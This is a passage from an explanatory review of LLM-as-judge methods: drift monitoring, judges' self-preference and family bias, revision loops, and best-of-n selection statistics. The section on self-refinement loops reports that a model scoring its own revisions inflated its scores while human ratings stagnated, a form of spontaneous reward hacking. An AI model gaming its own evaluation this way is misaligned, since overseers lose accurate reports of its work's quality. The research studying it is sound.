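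The output is one of three verdicts: "none", "system" or "judge". For each re-scored anchor, the software takes the gap between the judge's score and the human one, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and compares it with the average gap before monitoring began. It then updates a running total that starts at 1. The version that looks for a harsher judge is:

new total = old total × (1 + λ × (baseline gap − current gap))

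The stake λ depends only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the probability that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five criteria and two directions (harsher and more lenient) give ten totals, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long monitoring lasts. If a new judge lowered every gap by 0.1 and λ were 1, the total would grow by 10% at each anchor and pass 100 at the 49th, after about 245 outputs.

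A harsher judge also lowers the system's scores, so the system alarm may go off first. The verdict is therefore "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm or within the guard window after it, and "system" if only the system alarm has gone off by the end of that window.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the test identified the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 outputs. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 outputs, it identified the change in only 4 runs. The test never attributed the change to the system, but this was partly guaranteed because the new judge was more lenient and the system alarm responds only to falling scores. In a harder case, where the judging prompt was made stricter, the test attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

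In half of those 120 runs the system had also become worse, and the rule still counts a verdict of "judge" as correct. A developer who gets that verdict has to recalibrate the judge before drawing any conclusion about the system. Even when the judge had not changed, the monitor caught only 41 of 60 real declines in quality. But it raised false alarms in only 3% of runs where nothing had changed. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of such runs because each repetition is another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

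Anchors can also go out of date. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns against treating one-time human ratings of research ideas as permanent, because experts' standards change. When standards have changed, a gap between the judge and the old human scores may no longer mean that the judge is wrong. Frozen drafts also can't reveal errors that appear only as the policy's writing changes, so a developer has to add recent drafts with new human scores periodically.

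## Judges that score their own model's writing

Changing the judge can also change which model's writing scores highest. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own model's outputs higher than their quality warrants. A high score alone doesn't prove self-preference, because the judge's model may write well, and open-ended text has no answer key to check the score against.

### Why a high self-score proves little

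Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models write data science projects and grade one another's work as well as their own. On average, a model gave its own final project about 9 percentage points more than the other six graders did, but the gap varied widely:

| Model | Own grade minus the others' average |
|---|---|
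| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

Without Haiku and Gemini, the average gap is close to zero. Those two were also the most lenient graders of everyone's work, with an average mark of 78%, compared with 55% for Opus. Much of the 9-point gap therefore probably comes from differences in how strictly the models grade.

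Comparing the marks a judge gives its own work with the marks it gives other models' work cancels out the judge's severity, but not differences in the quality of the work. The other six graders gave Opus's final projects 94%, the highest mark of any writer, so it would be correct for Opus to rank its own work first. A usable measure of self-preference has to account for both severity and quality.

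### Using human scores as the measure of quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this with a regression. Leaving out a term for differences between criteria, the model is:

judge's score = a + b × human score + s × own + f × family

Here a represents the judge's severity, and b is how strongly its scores follow human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. The self-bias is s, and the family bias is f. The paper's illustration sets a to 0, b to 0.8 and s to 0.25. The judge then gives an answer that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if its own model wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

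Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers, and three trained annotators scored each answer. The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.00, which is small but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

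The human scores were a noisy measure of quality. The annotators' average agreement was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, partly because most answers got high marks. This noise makes the regression underestimate b, so if a judge's own answers really are better, the estimate of s includes some of that difference in quality. This may have inflated the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the stronger models. The results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with the average score from unrelated judges.

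### Different judges on the same answers

Another way to control for quality is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models answer 194 prompts and judge every pair of answers in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures bias toward a judge's own model family. "Support" is the share of comparisons that a family wins, with a tie or a verdict that reverses when the order is swapped counting as half a win.

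| Family | Support from its own judge | Its judge's support for the other families | Support from the other judges | Uncorrected bias | Corrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The uncorrected bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, so it is affected by differences in answer quality. The panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst, which makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair by this measure. The corrected bias compares the support a family gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three. Qwen and Yi are equal on this measure, and the corrected bias averages 6.7 points.

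Adding human verdicts to the analysis did not shrink the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only 66.5% of pairs. The judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the answers changed places. These pairs add nothing to the measured bias, so 6.7 points may be an underestimate. The bias was 21.1 points on pairs with stable verdicts, but those pairs are not a representative sample. All four model families date from 2024, and the effect may differ in current models.

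### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answers, so they needed no human scores. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Judges that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually justified. In mathematics pairs with one correct answer, when the largest Qwen judge chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. For the largest Llama judge, the figure was about 95%.

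A judge can reach high figures like these without being able to recognise a good answer. Suppose exactly one answer in each of 100 pairs is correct, and the judge's own model wrote the correct one in 95 pairs. A judge that always chose its own model's answer would be right 95% of the time without reading either answer.

When its own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own in 86% of pairs in mathematics and 73% in factual questions. More capable judges generally did this more often in such pairs than weaker ones, though fewer of their answers were wrong.

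Even 86% may not be favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to judge anyone else's solution to it. In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own.
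2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability of a vote for that one.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first.

They applied the control to the experiments of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Some of the results were:

| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
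|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, open-ended instructions | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, translation | 31.0% | +3.1 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The amount that remained varied widely between judges. On open-ended instructions, about a fifth remained across all judges, but more than half remained for Gemma 2 9B and none for the three smallest Qwen judges.

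The control assumes that the two losing answers are about equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues checked this in several ways and got similar results. On open-ended tasks, however, other language models judged which answer was worse, so their errors could affect the result in either direction. The figure for Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics is based on only 20 problems.

### Newer judges and rubrics

Later models differ even in the direction of the bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 open-ended questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer. The measure is:

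self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer in both orders − rate of choosing a given answer by another model in both orders

The second rate, the baseline, comes from pairs that don't include the judge's own answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. The mean bias over all 20 is only about +2 points, but it is a poor guide to the bias of any particular judge.

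The paired answers were less equal in quality than the 0.25-point threshold for "equal" implies. GPT-5 Chat's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by a median of 0.38 points. Some judges may have preferred their own answer because it was slightly better.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even when judges scored writing against yes-or-no criteria. On HealthBench, GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to wrongly mark an unmet criterion as met when judging its own outputs as when judging those of unrelated models.

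On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points too high out of 100, after a correction for how harshly each judge grades overall. Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored its own 1.5 points too high, while Llama 4 Maverick was neutral. These figures are measured against the majority vote of five judges, not against doctors' verdicts, so any error the five share would distort them.

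Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. In the headache rubric, "says when to see a doctor" would probably be affected more than a factual criterion. Self-preference also appeared when a program could check every criterion. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but 97% of its verdicts were right, so both kinds of error in the ratio were rare.

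On IFEval, judges also showed clearly more self-preference when comparing answers in pairs than when using rubrics or plain ratings. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own output more easily when another model's answer is next to it.

### Recognition or familiarity

One possible explanation for self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported a correlation between how well judges recognised their own news summaries and how strongly they preferred them. Pombal and colleagues found a similar correlation in rubric scoring. These correlations don't show that recognition causes the preference, because a distinctive style could make a text both easier to recognise and more appealing to the judge.

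The summary experiments also gave different results when Roytburg and colleagues repeated them with a control group. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave less support to their own inferior summaries than to other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 had decided which summaries were inferior, so human labels might change this result.

Familiarity is another explanation, and it doesn't require the judge to recognise anything. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict:

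perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that judges favour text with low perplexity, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. A perplexity of 2 means the model gave a typical token a probability of about one half.

Awuni and colleagues found that answers from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, while other families' answers had about 4. With quality and length held constant, an answer from the judge's own family had about 35% higher odds of winning. Once the analysis also held predictability constant, the advantage fell to about 12%. The link between predictability and winning is a correlation and may not be causal, because clear writing may be both better and easier to predict. The measurement covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

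Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link with perplexity than with self-recognition. The two studies are hard to compare because one examined pairwise verdicts on related models and the other rubric verdicts on the judge's own answers. Awuni and colleagues recommend a better test, an experiment that changes how predictable a text is without changing its quality.

The reason a judge favours its own model's writing matters when a developer uses the judge to pick among several drafts from one policy. A fixed bonus for authorship would not change the choice, because it would raise every draft's score equally. A bonus for familiar text would favour the most predictable draft, even if a less conventional one were better.

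Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they included the control group, and Qwen judges tended to favour themselves more after reasoning. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on IFEval, more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference.

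### Judges that share ancestry with the policy

Using a different model as the judge removes literal self-preference, but the judge may still be related to the policy, as in the family biases above. *Preference Leakage*, a 2025 paper by Li, Sun and colleagues, reports that judges also favoured models trained on synthetic data the judges had generated. The two models can come from different developers, so this relationship can't be identified from their names.

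A judge may also favour models that behave like it, even if they have no known common source. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 9 judges with 39 other models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in 14 subjects. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Leaving the judge's own model out of a ranking therefore does not make the ranking neutral.

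Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for an outsider to trace these connections, which may be complicated. In Alexander's projects, the assignment asked for a statement on the use of AI, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named Anthropic in all 21 of its final projects and never named DeepSeek. Training on text from Claude could explain this, but so could training on ordinary documents whose human authors mention using Claude.

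The choice of judges on a panel can change which answer wins. Awuni and colleagues compared several panels with one that represented all four model families equally. A panel with one judge from the same family as one of the candidates gave a different outcome in 18.5% of comparisons. Using only Qwen judges changed 22.1% of outcomes, and leaving one family out of the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4%.

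### One model writes, scores and rewrites

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied a revision loop in which one model plays both author and judge. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested changes. The author then rewrote the essay, and the loop repeated until each essay had been revised five times.

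The researchers ran the loop with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. They also varied whether the author and the judge could each see one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations gave 92 series of essays per model.

Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities scored the essays against the same rubric. Each essay had three annotators, and no annotator saw two essays from the same series, so they couldn't give credit for improvement over an earlier version. The same language model also scored every essay in a fresh context, without the dialogue between author and judge.

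With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while the human ratings stagnated and fell at the last revision. Both kept rising only for conventions. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also higher than the human ratings, but the human ratings improved in the later revisions, so the two diverged less.

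The judge with a fresh context stayed close to the human ratings of GPT-3.5's essays. Both judges were GPT-3.5 scoring GPT-3.5's own writing, so ordinary self-preference can't explain why the judge in the loop gave much higher scores. The difference between them was that the judge in the loop had access to the dialogue.

### Why shared context might inflate the score

For GPT-3.5, the gap between judge and human scores was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role was given three rounds and the other was given one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that the same model, given the same history, misreads the rubric in the same way in both roles, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly counts as improvements.

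A simpler possibility is that the judge rewards revisions for following its own advice. Suppose it asks for more depth in headache draft A, and the author adds posture, caffeine and screen glare. If that request is still in its context, the judge may raise the score from 6 to 8 because the author followed it. A judge with a fresh context has only the longer answer to score, so it can't reward the author for following the request.

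However, the judge rewarding the author for following its advice doesn't explain all the results. A judge that sees three rounds while the author sees one can still check whether the author followed its advice, but that setting showed no significant gap. Each setting had only 23 series of essays, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gap. Whatever the explanation, having a judge score the final draft in a fresh context checks the loop's own scores with little extra compute.

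Some loops also inflate scores through how they accept revisions. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), another early study of self-refinement, the loop kept a revision only if the same model rated it above the previous version. If five revisions leave a draft's quality unchanged, and the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the highest of the six scores will still be about 0.8 points above the true average.

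### Revision loops with current models

No published study seems to have repeated Pan's experiment with current models and human raters. Alexander's study, from November 2026, comes closest. After each of the first two submissions, the writer received the grader's marks and comments on 26 rubric items, along with a report on whether its code ran. Each revision started in a new session, without the long shared dialogue of the essay loop.

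The in-loop score rose from 59% to 76% on average over two revisions. About a third of the gain came from fewer projects receiving an automatic zero for faults such as presenting simulated data as real. To separate the effect of feedback from that of extra time, Alexander also had the models revise without feedback, and had them write a single version with the whole time allowance. The six models that had not written the project gave these average marks:

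| Writer | Revised with feedback | Revised without feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 78% | 85% |

Feedback helped on average, but it made almost no difference to the two strongest writers. The outside graders were also language models, so they may share some of the in-loop grader's errors.

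When the same grader marked the same project three times, its marks differed by almost 4 points on average. About 45% of the score changes after the first revision and 51% after the second were smaller than the grader's own variation, so a rule such as "keep revising until the score stops rising" would often respond to noise.

A high final score did not mean that a project was correct. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well. Only one of them, simulated data, lowered the scores substantially. If a grader doesn't mark down a fault, its feedback gives the writer little reason to fix it.

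Two other recent loops did have human raters, and both produced real improvements. *ACE* (2026) describes a slide-editing system in which GPT-5.5 guided the revisions and also scored them. The score it gave for following instructions rose by 0.94 points. Scores from Claude and Gemini judges outside the loop rose by 0.61 and 0.56 on the same slides. In a blind comparison, 26 people preferred the revised slides.

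The outside judges measured smaller gains, which may mean that about a third of the improvement was specific to GPT-5.5's scoring preferences. The judges may also have used the scale differently, since the Gemini judge's scores showed a larger gain in visual quality than GPT-5.5's did (1.33 against 0.78). In the main version of the system, Claude wrote the slides and GPT-5.5 judged them, so neither model judged its own work.

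*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to write replies to pro-Russian propaganda, score them while imitating 18 real users, and revise the instructions for the next reply, for up to 25 rounds. The judges had a record of earlier rounds, yet human raters confirmed that the replies had improved. In one group of narratives, emotional engagement scores rose and then levelled off, while persuasiveness scores fluctuated without a steady gain.

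## Choosing the best of several drafts by score

Best-of-n selection keeps the draft with the highest judge score, breaking ties at random. Unlike a revision loop, it does not change the drafts in response to the judge. How much this improves the output depends on how many drafts there are, how much they differ in quality, and how well the judge ranks drafts for the same prompt.

### The expected gain

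Suppose that, for any one prompt, the drafts' scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. This within-prompt correlation measures how well the judge and the reference agree on which drafts are better.

A draft whose score is s standard deviations above the prompt's average then has an expected quality r × s standard deviations above average. The winning score is, on average, mₙ standard deviations above average, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.03 for n = 4). The winner's expected quality is therefore r × mₙ standard deviations above average. If σ is the standard deviation of quality among the drafts, then:

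expected gain = r × σ × mₙ

A perfect judge has r = 1 and gains σ × mₙ. Dividing one by the other leaves r, so a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.5 gets half of the possible gain, however many drafts there are. This share is called recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random draft) / (quality of the best draft − quality of a random draft)

All three quantities are averages over many prompts. In the table below, the drafts have an average quality of 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's scores equal quality plus noise, with r = 0.5.

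| Drafts | mₙ | Winner's quality, perfect judge | Winner's quality, r = 0.5 | Winner's score, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 60.3 | 55.1 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 85.3 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 73.4 | 61.7 | 96.9 |

Each extra draft adds less than the one before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the upper limit on mₙ as √(2 log n), which grows very slowly. Going from four drafts to sixteen adds 3.7 points here and takes four times the compute. With a better judge (r = 0.86), four drafts would reach the same quality.

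### Why the winner's score is too high

The last column rises much faster than the winner's quality. With four drafts, the winner's score averages 70.6 but its quality averages only 55.1, even though the judge has no bias. A draft wins partly because it is good and partly because noise raised its score. When scores are quality plus noise, only a fraction r² of the winner's lead over the average reflects quality, which is a quarter in this example. The gap between the winner's score and its quality grows from about 15 points with four drafts to about 35 with 64.

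A developer therefore shouldn't report winning scores as a measure of quality, or compare them with a fixed threshold for publication. Scoring the winner again gives a fairer figure, because the noise in the second score didn't affect which draft was chosen. In this example, the second score would average 55.1. But if the judge is biased towards something in the winning draft, the second score will have the same bias.

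### A test on 5,000 prompts

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, published in March 2026, Eddie Landesberg measured recovery on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers of similar quality. Two came from the same Llama 3.3 70B set-up, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and a reference label between 0 and 1 represented the answer's quality.

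| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation across all answers (global correlation) | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with the same score | 67% |
| Untied pairs that the judge ordered correctly | 68% |
| Prompts where the judge chose the best answer | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

A random choice would find the best answer 25% of the time. A developer who looked only at the global correlation of 0.47 would probably expect much more than a fifth of the possible improvement.

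Ties are part of the reason. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and when several answers share the top score, the software picks one at random. The number of available scores may matter less than how evenly the judge uses them. In Landesberg's simulation, cutting a continuous scale to 20 evenly used levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while cutting it to five lowered recovery to 40.8%. A judge that gives most good answers the same two or three scores has a much coarser scale in practice.

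Averaging repeated scores breaks many ties. In a pilot with 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score 99% of the time, and averaging five scores per answer cut the rate of ties to 29%. But the share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which could be due to chance. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, gave most of that gain with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

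Judges that use a rubric can also produce fewer ties if they score each criterion on a finer scale. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer ties among answers to the same prompt in all eight settings, but they were not consistently more accurate.

### Agreement between prompts and within them

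A judge can have a high global correlation and still choose the worst draft every time. In this invented example, all the answers to the first prompt are good and all the answers to the second are poor:

| Prompt | Draft | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Easy | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Easy | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Hard | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hard | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The global correlation is 0.81 because the judge gives higher scores to the answers to the easy prompt, which are better. Within each prompt, the correlation is −1. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the agreement that produces the 0.81 is useless for selection.

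The same split works for real data. Each set of scores has some variance between prompts (differences in the prompts' averages) and some within them (differences among answers to one prompt). The global correlation combines the two:

global r = √(B₁ × B₂) × between-prompt r + √(W₁ × W₂) × within-prompt r

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance between prompts for the judge and the reference, and W₁ and W₂ are the shares within prompts. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the judge's variance and 81% of the reference's was between prompts, which leaves 26% and 19% within them. The second term is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. A judge that could not rank answers to the same prompt at all would still have a global correlation of about 0.41.

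Easy comparisons also inflate validation figures. Each prompt in the data had a fifth answer, which a model had written to be deliberately unhelpful. Adding it to the test raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge was no better at separating the other four answers, but it correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that included an unhelpful answer, and those pairs raised the average. Any test set that leaves out close calls, as LitBench did when it dropped stories with similar vote totals, has a milder form of this problem. To predict how a judge will do in best-of-n, a developer needs to test it on drafts as similar to each other as the ones it will choose between.

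Recalibrating scores with a formula that preserves their order doesn't help select better drafts, because the same draft still comes first. Across five judges, it raised the global correlation by about 23% on average but changed recovery by only −0.3 percentage points. A formula that also used answer length raised recovery by 2.6 points, mainly by breaking ties, but made the judges misrank more of the untied pairs.

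### How well the formula predicts recovery

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts. The "predicted" column is simply the within-prompt correlation written as a percentage.

| Judge | Global r | Within-prompt r | Predicted recovery | Actual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 70% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 42% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 47% | 43.6% |
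| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 27% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 23% | 18.6% |

The predictions are off by about 3.5 points on average, which is close for a formula that assumes normal distributions and no ties.

For best-of-4, the paper puts the within-prompt correlation needed for 25% recovery at 0.17, for 50% at 0.42 and for 75% at 0.76. The upper two thresholds fit both the formula and the results for the five judges. The lowest looks too low, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and the judge in the main test both had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered less than 25%. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes useful in practice at a correlation of 0.4, but this depends on how much a developer pays for each draft and how much the drafts vary.

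The formula can also fail badly. On two other test sets, RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer2, the within-prompt correlations were almost identical (0.63 and 0.62), but recovery was 86.7% on RewardBench 2 and 49.5% on HelpSteer2. The sets differ in how quality varies among the answers and in how often scores tie. A developer with reference labels should therefore calculate recovery directly.

In most real uses of best-of-n, all the drafts come from one policy, which probably makes them harder to tell apart. In a pilot of this setup, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four drafts from Llama 3.3 70B. The global correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. With 24 prompts, the estimate is too imprecise to show that the formula fails here, but the paper has no larger test of this case.

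### Who made the reference labels

The paper takes its reference labels from an earlier data release. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five kinds of answer. GPT-5 produced those labels by scoring every answer once from 0 to 100, so "quality" in the main test and the five-judge table almost certainly means GPT-5's score.

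Using GPT-5's labels could make GPT-5.2, the judge with the highest recovery, look better than it is, because models from the same developer may share preferences. Or GPT-5.2 may be the best of the five judges. GPT-5 ran at temperature 1, so its labels contain noise, which lowers the measured correlation for every judge.

It is also uncertain which model was the main judge. The 2026 paper lists GPT-5 at temperature 0, but Landesberg and Narayan reported that this setting was not available for GPT-5 at the time of their experiments, and their judge was the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would be strangely low for GPT-5 against its own labels, given that GPT-5.2 reached 0.70, but it is close to the 0.29 that GPT-4.1-nano reached in a separate test against GPT-5.2. The main scores may therefore have come from GPT-4.1-nano. If so, the 21% recovery measures how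 well a cheap judge reproduces a strong model's choices, and it would be a poor estimate for a strong judge.

A test on mathematics did not need labels made by a model, because each answer is either correct or not. On 512 problems with 32 answers each, the judge had a global correlation of 0.38, a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%. The gap between the two correlations was smaller here, as the decomposition predicts, because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. The paper has no comparable test that uses human ratings of open-ended answers from a single policy.

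### Pairwise judgments

Asking which of two drafts is better forces the judge to separate drafts that would get the same score. Landesberg compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs of answers:

| Method | Ties | Recovery (best of two) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise judgments | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The improvement came largely from the ties. In 3,662 pairs, the pointwise scores were equal but one answer was better according to the reference. The pairwise judge chose a winner in almost all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Both recovery figures are somewhat too high for hard choices, because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer. If the pointwise scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the pairwise verdicts from GPT-5, which is uncertain, part of the improvement came from using a better model.

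The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, in which the judge compared every pair among four answers:

| Judge | Prompts | Pointwise, 4 calls | Pairwise, 6 calls | Pairwise, 4 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The full pairwise method recovered less of the possible gain and used more than twice as many tokens. But the samples are small, and for both judges four comparisons did better than six. Extra comparisons should normally help, so this suggests that much of the variation is noise. The test gives no good reason to use pairwise judging in best-of-4, but it doesn't prove that pointwise scoring is better. GPT-5's 79.8% with pointwise scores is another sign that the judge in the main test was a weaker model.

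Pairwise judging also adds position bias. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) describes it as a recurrent problem even for strong judges, though its size varied greatly between judges in tests by Norman and colleagues. Suppose four drafts are equally good and the software always shows the earlier draft first. If the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time, draft 1 wins an average of 1.8 of its three comparisons and draft 4 wins 1.2. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the bias more reliably but doubles the number of calls.

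Pairwise comparison may also amplify a judge's other biases. Landesberg cites *The Comparative Trap*, a 2025 paper by Jeong and colleagues, as evidence of this, and Pombal and colleagues found that pairwise comparison amplified self-preference on IFEval. One plausible reason is that differences in length or polish are easier to notice when two drafts are side by side.

The cost depends on how many comparisons the developer wants:

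| Method | Calls for n drafts | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | n | 4 | 16 |
| Every pair, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 120 |
| Every pair, both orders | n(n − 1) | 12 | 240 |
| Knockout, both orders | 2(n − 1) | 6 | 30 |
| One fixed opponent, both orders | 2(n − 1) | 6 | 30 |

In a knockout tournament, the loser of each comparison drops out, so one wrong verdict can eliminate the best draft. If the judge gets each comparison right 80% of the time, the best of four drafts wins both its comparisons 64% of the time, and the best of sixteen wins all four of its comparisons 41% of the time.

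Comparing every draft with one fixed opponent, called an anchor, can fail to separate drafts that do equally well against it. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested anchors for ranking 22 models. Even with the most informative anchor, 39% of the results failed to separate two models for this reason. With the strongest model as anchor, 55% did. Models of middling ability made the best anchors for ranking. They may work less well for best-of-n, because all the good drafts would beat a middling one and the judge would never compare them with each other.

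Another option is to keep pointwise scores and send only the doubtful prompts to a more trusted judge. In Landesberg's pilot, asking the judge for a 95% range with each score identified those prompts better than the gap between the top two scores, which is a poor guide. When a quarter of the prompts could be checked, choosing those with wide ranges achieved 26% of the improvement that an ideal choice would have made over a random one, compared with 5% when choosing by the score gap.

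### When more drafts make the result worse

In the normal model, a larger n always helps, if only a little. That conclusion depends on the judge's errors being unrelated to quality and rarely extreme. As n grows, the winner tends to come from a smaller fraction of drafts at the top of the score range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 drafts, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a judge that ranks the other 99% well can still choose badly.

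Their October 2026 analysis shows how the result depends on the kind of error, when quality itself has an upper limit:

| Error in the scores | What happens as n grows |
|---|---|
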